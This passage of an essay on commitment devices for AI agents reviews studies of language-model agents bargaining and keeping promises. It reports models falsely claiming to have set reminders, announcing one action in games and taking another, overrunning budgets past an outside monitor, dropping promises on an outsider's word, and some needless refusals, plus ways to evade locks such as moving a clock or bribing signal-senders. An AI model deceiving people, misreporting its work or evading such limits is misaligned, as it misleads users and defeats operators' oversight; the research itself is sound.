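Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. (The paper's table has −5.5 in the last row, but this formula gives −4, which an even chance of joint control or war would produce.) The two games have the same strategic structure, so the countries should play them the same way, and every outcome is at least as good for both as in the original game. The extra value comes from letting one country control the whole seaway, including the other's established part. This is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, more in total than control of the disputed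 part alone. A lottery that favours the first country by two to one gives it 5 on average and the second country 2. Neither country would claim the whole seaway by default, because announcing a claim to the disputed part is better for it whatever the other does.

A token game of this kind can't help A and B. Every outcome except the deadlock already uses the whole data centre, so a 60–40 or 40–60 split can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other. Rescaling the payoffs enough to soften the deadlock would therefore make some other outcome worse for one of them. They could use another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, in which players credibly reveal what they would have done and commit in advance to a response for each combination of these choices. This can always improve on a game that might otherwise end inefficiently. But A would have to prove that it would have locked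 in 60%, which brings back much of the need to see inside the agent.

Another possible way around this requirement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can make his agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if it carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. If the agent cares slightly more about the burning than the advertisements, the rival has a reason to switch threats.

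Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models respond to surrogate threats in the same way as ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model or using a three-step procedure worked much better than simply instructing it. In the procedure, a model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and gives only the rewritten threat to a fresh copy, which decides how to respond. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The rival still has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate, but DiGiovanni suggests that verifying a change of goals could be easier than verifying how a program would respond to every possible opponent.

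### Commitments that shut out renegotiation

An early commitment can make renegotiation impossible. If A's operator installs the rule "demand 60% and never accept anything else after a clash", A can't add a renegotiation program later, even if both agents would welcome it. DiGiovanni calls this implementation lock-out. His example is a safety rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even though the people who wrote the rule would probably have wanted it to. They could have included an exception that allows surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human.

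Agents that are still able to renegotiate can also lose the incentive to do so, which DiGiovanni calls incentive lock-out. The order of decisions may matter. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands, it still dislikes the threats that those demands might provoke. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will absorb the threats, the owner has little reason to moderate them. Other agents may then refuse to redirect their threats. For a similar reason, A's operator should decide on renegotiation early but not use it to justify raising A's demand.

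DiGiovanni thinks AI systems powerful enough to wage a catastrophic conflict would probably discover these arrangements without help, but he isn't certain enough to ignore the risk that earlier systems or their operators will have closed off the option. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports initial tests of whether models are willing to make such commitments, though it has few people to continue the work. Even before the theory is complete, A's operator can write the 60% demand so that A may accept a different outcome after a clash, provided that the outcome is better for both agents than a deadlock and gives B no more than the 40% it could have had by conceding.

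## How AI agents handle promises, end dates and releases

A renegotiation program helps only if the agent follows its code. But most of today's AI agents run on language models, which make commitments in ordinary sentences. Such a model may forget a commitment, let the wrong person cancel it, or promise something it cannot do. The software around the model must therefore record who must do what for whom, until when, and who may cancel it.

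### What a commitment record contains

Researchers designed such records for software agents more than two decades ago. *Resolving Commitments among Autonomous Agents* (Mallya, Yolum and Singh, 2003) gives each commitment an identifier, a debtor who must act, a creditor who is owed the action, and a condition that the debtor must bring about. The identifier prevents double counting. If A promises B five machine-hours on two occasions, a single delivery of five hours shouldn't settle both promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a record that also includes a triggering event, a time window and a release term. The table applies this second record to two commitments that A might make.

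| Field | A's promise to B | A's demand for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Debtor** | A | A |
| **Creditor** | B | An outsider, such as the company that runs the data centre |
| **Action** | Leave 40% of the capacity free | Refuse any smaller share |
| **Triggering event** | B starts its monthly run | B makes an offer |
| **Window** | Every hour of the run | 2.23 months from publication |
| **Who may release A** | B, or someone B names | The outsider, under rules fixed in advance |

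The creditor of the demand can't be B, who would release A at once.

Mallya and colleagues take six operations on these records from Singh's earlier work:

- **Create:** the debtor makes the commitment.
- **Discharge:** the debtor fulfils it.
- **Cancel:** the debtor ends it alone, usually by making another commitment as compensation.
- **Release:** the creditor frees the debtor.
- **Delegate:** the debtor hands the duty to another agent.
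- **Assign:** the creditor hands the claim to another agent.

A right to cancel with compensation is a paid exit. For a lock to bind A, the software must not let A cancel at will. Delegation also needs care, because it closes the old record and opens a new one with a different debtor. In Mallya and colleagues' logic, the new record keeps the same condition and time limits, so A couldn't escape the end date by passing the negotiation to a successor system.

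They also distinguish a duty to do something at some point within a period from a duty to maintain something throughout it. If A has to deliver 100 machine-hours by Friday, it can be idle until Thursday. If it has to leave 40% of the capacity free all week, it breaks the promise in the first hour that it uses more than 60%. A breach can also occur before the deadline, as soon as fulfilment becomes impossible.

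A badly chosen time window can make a promise worthless. Mallya and colleagues describe a rental company that guarantees its cars for two days but closes at weekends. A customer who rents on a Friday can't make a claim on the guarantee before it runs out. A trial period would be just as useless to B if it began and ended while B's operator was offline.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) add limits on the resources an agent may use. They cite a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs and permitted tools, a budget for each resource, a start time and duration, criteria for success, and events that end the contract early. Once active, the contract ends when the agent meets the criteria, a budget is used up, the time runs out, or someone outside cancels it. If the agent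 delegates work to other agents, their combined budgets can't exceed its own.

An agent has to stop working when its contract expires, whereas the end of A's lock frees A to accept less than the 60% it demanded. Software that confused the two might shut A down on the day its lock expired.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Without a contract, the agents could go through up to six rounds and used an average of 34,606 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). With a contract that limited them to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, they used an average of 3,461, or 90% fewer. Some of that reduction comes from the lower limit on rounds. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60.0% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

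Models often overrun their budgets even when told what they are, so Ye and Tan also use an outside monitor that checks consumption after each step and halts the agent if it is over budget. The monitor can't interrupt a call to the model in progress. In another of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Similarly, if the data centre checks A's usage only between jobs, one long job could carry A past its 60% share or past its end date.

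### Promises with nothing behind them

An end date also needs something that will act when it arrives. Suppose agent A promises to free some capacity on Friday night but runs only when someone sends it a message. If nobody messages it then, the capacity stays occupied. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that neither the agent's tools nor the system running it can carry out.

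One study tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow. In the barest setup, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, and they failed in 45.9% of their responses. In 37.2% they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have already done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The best of the four models failed in 35.5% and the worst in 59.7%.

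OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases, mainly because it usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged the responses in this experiment, including its own. Human annotators found that it judged the open models too strictly, but even if every doubtful case is counted in the open models' favour, their failure rate is still 31.5%.

A scheduling tool lowered the open models' failure rate to 14.8%, but the models still failed to use the tool for 7.6% of the promises that depended on it, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models. The table shows the change in percentage points.

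| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers** | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| **Instruct it to use a tool or decline** | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| **Check each reply and rewrite the failures** | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting a reply makes it honest, but it doesn't schedule anything, so the user still gets no reminder.

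The study examines single replies and checks only that the model called a suitable tool, not that it entered the right date. It can therefore show that a model made a promise without setting up a way to carry it out, but not that an agent that did set one up would keep its promise when it had a reason to break it. If A promises B to free capacity on Friday, B should ask to see the entry in the data centre's scheduler and find out who can delete it.

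### Who can talk an agent out of a promise

An agent that can keep its promise may still drop it because the wrong person told it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. A team member, say Alice, asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone then cancels the request: Alice herself, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. By default, only Alice and the colleague she named have standing, the right to release the assistant from its promise.

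Wei and colleagues ran six models through 1,440 such episodes and based their results on the 1,080 that they hadn't used to tune the prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is for a model with no instructions about cancellation, and the second is for a model told that only the requester or someone she names may cancel. The last column counts cases in which the model didn't check with Alice first.

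| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Carries out a promise after a valid release | Drops a promise on the word of someone without standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 8%, 6% | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 8%, 6% | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 64%, 67% | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 36%, 28% | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 31%, 25% | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% |
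| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 17%, 17% | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% |

Some of the dropped promises have innocent explanations. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped uncancelled promises only when Alice had asked it to post an announcement but hadn't given it the text. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when an outsider had, so it was mostly forgetting them.

The two smallest Qwen and Gemma models tended to acknowledge Alice's cancellation and then do the task anyway when the condition was met. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the conversation but deferred to whoever had spoken. Without instructions, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when an ordinary colleague directly cancelled it. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

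If A behaved like most of these models, another user of the data centre could take the capacity A had reserved for B by telling A to forget the reservation, without breaking any code or paying any penalty.

The models responded differently to a longer delay between the attempted cancellation and the condition coming true. Without instructions, Llama dropped 44% of promises after an outsider's message when the delay was one step, and 81% when it was twenty. For GPT-6 Luna, the rate fell from 63% to 54%. A long delay may make a model less likely to act on the promise, but it may also make the model less likely to act on the invalid cancellation. Twenty steps of chat is also an easy test for commitments that may have to last for months.

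Wei and colleagues then gave the models parts of a commitment record. A note that named only the open promise and its creditor made the models less likely to obey outsiders. But with this note, Gemma carried out released promises 74% of the time, up from 53%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded valid releases, the rate fell to 32%.

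The models did better still with a ledger that they updated themselves, and Gemma's rate fell to 4%. But models without instructions about cancellation recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on these false entries. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of all cases correctly with both the ledger and the instructions, but only 49% with the instructions alone. An agent therefore needs to know both the current status of a promise and who is allowed to change it.

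These assistants gained nothing by dropping a promise, and their colleagues weren't trying to defraud anyone. The errors are mistakes of memory and judgement, and the experiment can't show how the models would behave if they benefited from breaking a promise.

### What models do after announcing a plan

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Agents faced no penalty for making an announcement and did not have to follow it.

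In one game, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In another, each agent decides how much to put into a shared pot. A third pays everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, and a fourth requires at least one volunteer to bear a cost. The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced, in groups of five agents using the same model.

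| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, shared bill** | 100% | 6% in round 2, then 12–28% |
| **GPT-5.2, shared bill** | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| **GPT-5.2, shared pot** | 97–100% | 1% by round 9 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick, lowest effort** | 72% | 10% by round 10 |
| **GPT-5.2, volunteering** | 10% | 33–38% by round 5 |

A model's record in one game said little about how it would behave in another. Claude never departed from its announcements in the lowest-effort game, but did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteering game. Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in their private plans. (A written plan may not reflect what actually drives a model's choice.)

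Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the other players. In the shared-bill game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, while GPT agents, who ordered the expensive meal, earned 2.00. Honest agents didn't always cooperate, either. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they announced the expensive meal truthfully. Their trust in each other rose, but they still earned only 2.00.

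Llama acted as if the other agents would do what they announced, whereas GPT and Claude did not. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap lasted through all ten rounds, and it widened when Llama announced last and so received more promises before choosing.

Newer models have since replaced these three, and the rates may have changed. The experiment shows only what models do when nothing enforces their announcements. An agent that breaks every announcement could still be reliable when bound by a mechanism it can't override, and ten honest rounds don't prevent an agent from defecting in the eleventh. The results give B a reason to ask which parts of A's promise would hold if A wanted to break it.

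### Penalties that nobody can call off

A penalty for breaking a promise deters little if the parties or a court can cancel the penalty afterwards. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, propose smart contracts as a remedy, particularly against the hold-up of a partner who has already invested.

Courts find hold-up hard to police because a forced change of terms can look like a sensible response to new circumstances. In a famous American case, fishermen whom a company had taken from San Francisco to Alaska refused to work unless it raised their pay for the season from $50 to $100. The company agreed, but accounts differ on whether it did so under pressure or because conditions had changed. The trial court enforced the raise, and the appeal court reversed the decision.

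Holden and Malani propose that the parties write the penalty into a smart contract when they sign. If either party later makes a forbidden demand, the code sends that party's money to outsiders. It could also send the money to new accounts and publish the keys, so that the first person to use them can take it. If a court ordered the other party to compensate the penalized party, the code could raise the penalty by the same amount to cancel out the compensation.

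The parties might still evade the penalty through a second deal. Suppose A has agreed to pay B 30 a month for a data-cleaning service, and B has spent money adapting it to A's files. If A wants to force the price down to 24, it can pay the full 30 and make B sell it another service, worth 10, for 4. The smart contract records that A paid the agreed price, but B has lost 6 on the second deal.

The code would have to monitor everything else that A and B buy from each other to catch this. Holden and Malani suggest giving it access to A and B's accounts and messages, though it couldn't follow private conversations. Software agents may be easier to monitor than people, since all their messages could be logged. But the firms that own A and B could still make the second deal themselves. Banning further deals between A and B would stop the evasion, but it would also block a lot of legitimate business.

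The penalty is also limited to the value of the assets that the code can reach. Ye and Tan point out that many agents exist for a single task and then disappear, so sanctioning the agent itself is pointless. The deposit would have to belong to the operator.

Mistakes are a further problem. If an employee accidentally sends a draft offer, the code can't let the company withdraw it, because then the company could also call a real offer a mistake. This is a serious objection for agents like those in Wei and colleagues' experiment, because a model that drops a promise when a bystander tells it to would forfeit the deposit even if it didn't mean to cheat.

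An irreversible penalty can also block useful changes. When parties lack the information for a more selective design, Holden and Malani advise them to rule out renegotiation only if they expect hold-up to cost them more than inflexibility.

### Who controls the order, the clock and the amendments

Even an automatic penalty depends on whoever records the events that trigger it. On a public ledger, a block producer chooses which messages to add next and in what order. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) explains how producers can exploit this by looking at other people's pending messages, simulating the results, and inserting their own message just before or after those messages.

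This could undermine the Boomerang protocol, which favours whichever agent publishes its commitment first. In the running case, the first agent gets 60% of the capacity and the second gets 40%, so each would pay a producer up to 20 points to be first. If they bid against each other, the winner pays the producer nearly all of that advantage, and each agent ends up with about 40%.

An attacker can also block a rival's messages. Sun and colleagues mention flooding the network so that the coordinating system doesn't see the other agents' commitments. If B has until midnight to withdraw its demand, an attacker who blocks the withdrawal message until then could keep B bound to the demand.

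Random end dates are also vulnerable to bribery. Sun and colleagues describe two drivers at a junction who follow random signals, such as "fast" for one and "stop" for the other. A driver earns 4.3 on average if the signals are fair and 7 if it always gets the good signal, so it has a reason to bribe whoever sends the signals. No single signal proves that anyone cheated. Likewise, if A can pay whoever runs the draw that ends its lock, B can't tell whether an early end was due to luck or a bribe.

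Fixed end dates need a clock that neither side can set. If A's lock reads the time from A's own server, A's operator can end the lock early by moving the clock forward. The company that runs the data centre could keep time for both agents, but only if it has no stake in which of them wins.

If an agreement lets a party leave when a certain event happens, someone must report that event accurately, and language models are poor judges of such reports. In some of the episodes in Wei et al., a colleague claimed that the promised action had become impossible. The assistant had a tool to check the claim, but without instructions about cancellation, four of the six models used it in at most 35% of runs, and even GPT-6.1 Sol used it in only 65%. If A can leave an agreement when its machines fail, a separate monitoring system should confirm the failure.

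The power to amend the code may matter most, since it can override every other provision. Suppose A's operator holds a key that lets it change the smart contract, but each change takes effect only after a delay. B then only has to wait out that delay, even if the lock nominally lasts for years. A's demand for 60% is therefore effective only if the delay is at least 2.23 months, the same minimum as for a fixed term. The delay must also apply to changes to the delay itself. Otherwise the operator could reduce it to zero and then remove the lock.

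Giving A and B joint control of the key would let them cancel threats by agreement again. An outside keyholder prevents this, but then each agent has a reason to influence the keyholder.

### Proving what an agent runs and forgets

An agent can also restrict itself by running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Such hardware can prove to outsiders which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers what agents could do if they used this hardware to commit to forgetting.

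A seller can verifiably forget past sales instead of promising not to use them to set prices. Suppose A sells B spare capacity on two days. B's value for a day's capacity is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A remembers the first day, it will raise its price after a sale. B foresees this and is more reluctant to buy on the first day. In Schlegel and Sun's example, A charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if B bought and 0.3 if B didn't, and earns 0.45 in total on average. If A verifiably forgets the first day, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

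The same technique could help A and B understand each other before they commit. B could let a copy of A inspect B's workload inside the protected hardware. The copy would report only whether B needs 45% of the capacity, and the hardware would then delete the rest. This would let A check B's claim without learning details it could use later.

But forgetting can also make a threat firmer. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer haggling with a carpet seller. If the buyer visibly forgets how long they have been haggling, waiting can't wear him down, so the seller gives in. A could hold out for 60% in this way. If B did the same, neither would ever yield, because neither would remember how long it had waited. An agent that forgets how much time has passed also can't apply its own end date, so something outside the part that forgets would have to track the time.

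Researchers have extracted secrets from trusted hardware by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory they use. Attestation can prove that A runs a certain model with the instruction to refuse anything less than 60%, but not that the model will follow the instruction. This limit matters more for language models than for short programs, and it also applies to cryptographic proofs that a model produced a given output. According to Sun and colleagues, these proofs also multiplied running time by 10 to 20 in 2023, even for models as small as GPT-2.

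### How reliable a commitment has to be

Theories of program games assume that agents can read each other's code and that the code runs as written. Models of bargaining usually assume that a commitment either holds for its full term or fails with a known probability. Language models don't fit either assumption well. Agent B may have agent A's complete code and instructions and still have to estimate how often A would forget its demand or be talked out of it.

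This uncertainty can weaken a promise much more than a threat. Suppose A demands 60% of the capacity and B thinks the demand will hold with probability q. B gets 40% if it gives way. If it resists, it gets nothing when the demand holds and half when it doesn't. B should therefore give way if 0.4 ≥ 0.5(1 − q), which means q is at least 20%. Now suppose A promises to keep buying B's data-cleaning service at a fixed price. B would have to spend 10 to adapt the service and would save 12 if A kept the promise. B should invest only if 12q ≥ 10, so q must be at least about 83%.

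An agent that keeps half its commitments could therefore still frighten B into giving up capacity, but it couldn't persuade B to invest. This counts against Leskelä's view that threats should be harder to make credible than offers of cooperation, because a threat may need so little credibility that its target gains little by refusing to help verify it.

Better models will probably narrow the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer empty promises than the small models and, with clear instructions, almost never let an outsider cancel a valid one. But none of the three experiments on promises combined a restriction that the model couldn't openly undo, a strong reason to escape it, and months to look for a way out. Until someone tests that combination, A's operator has good reason to keep the restriction outside the model. The data centre's scheduler can enforce A's share and its end date, and accept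 a release only from the party entitled to give one, while the model negotiates within those limits.
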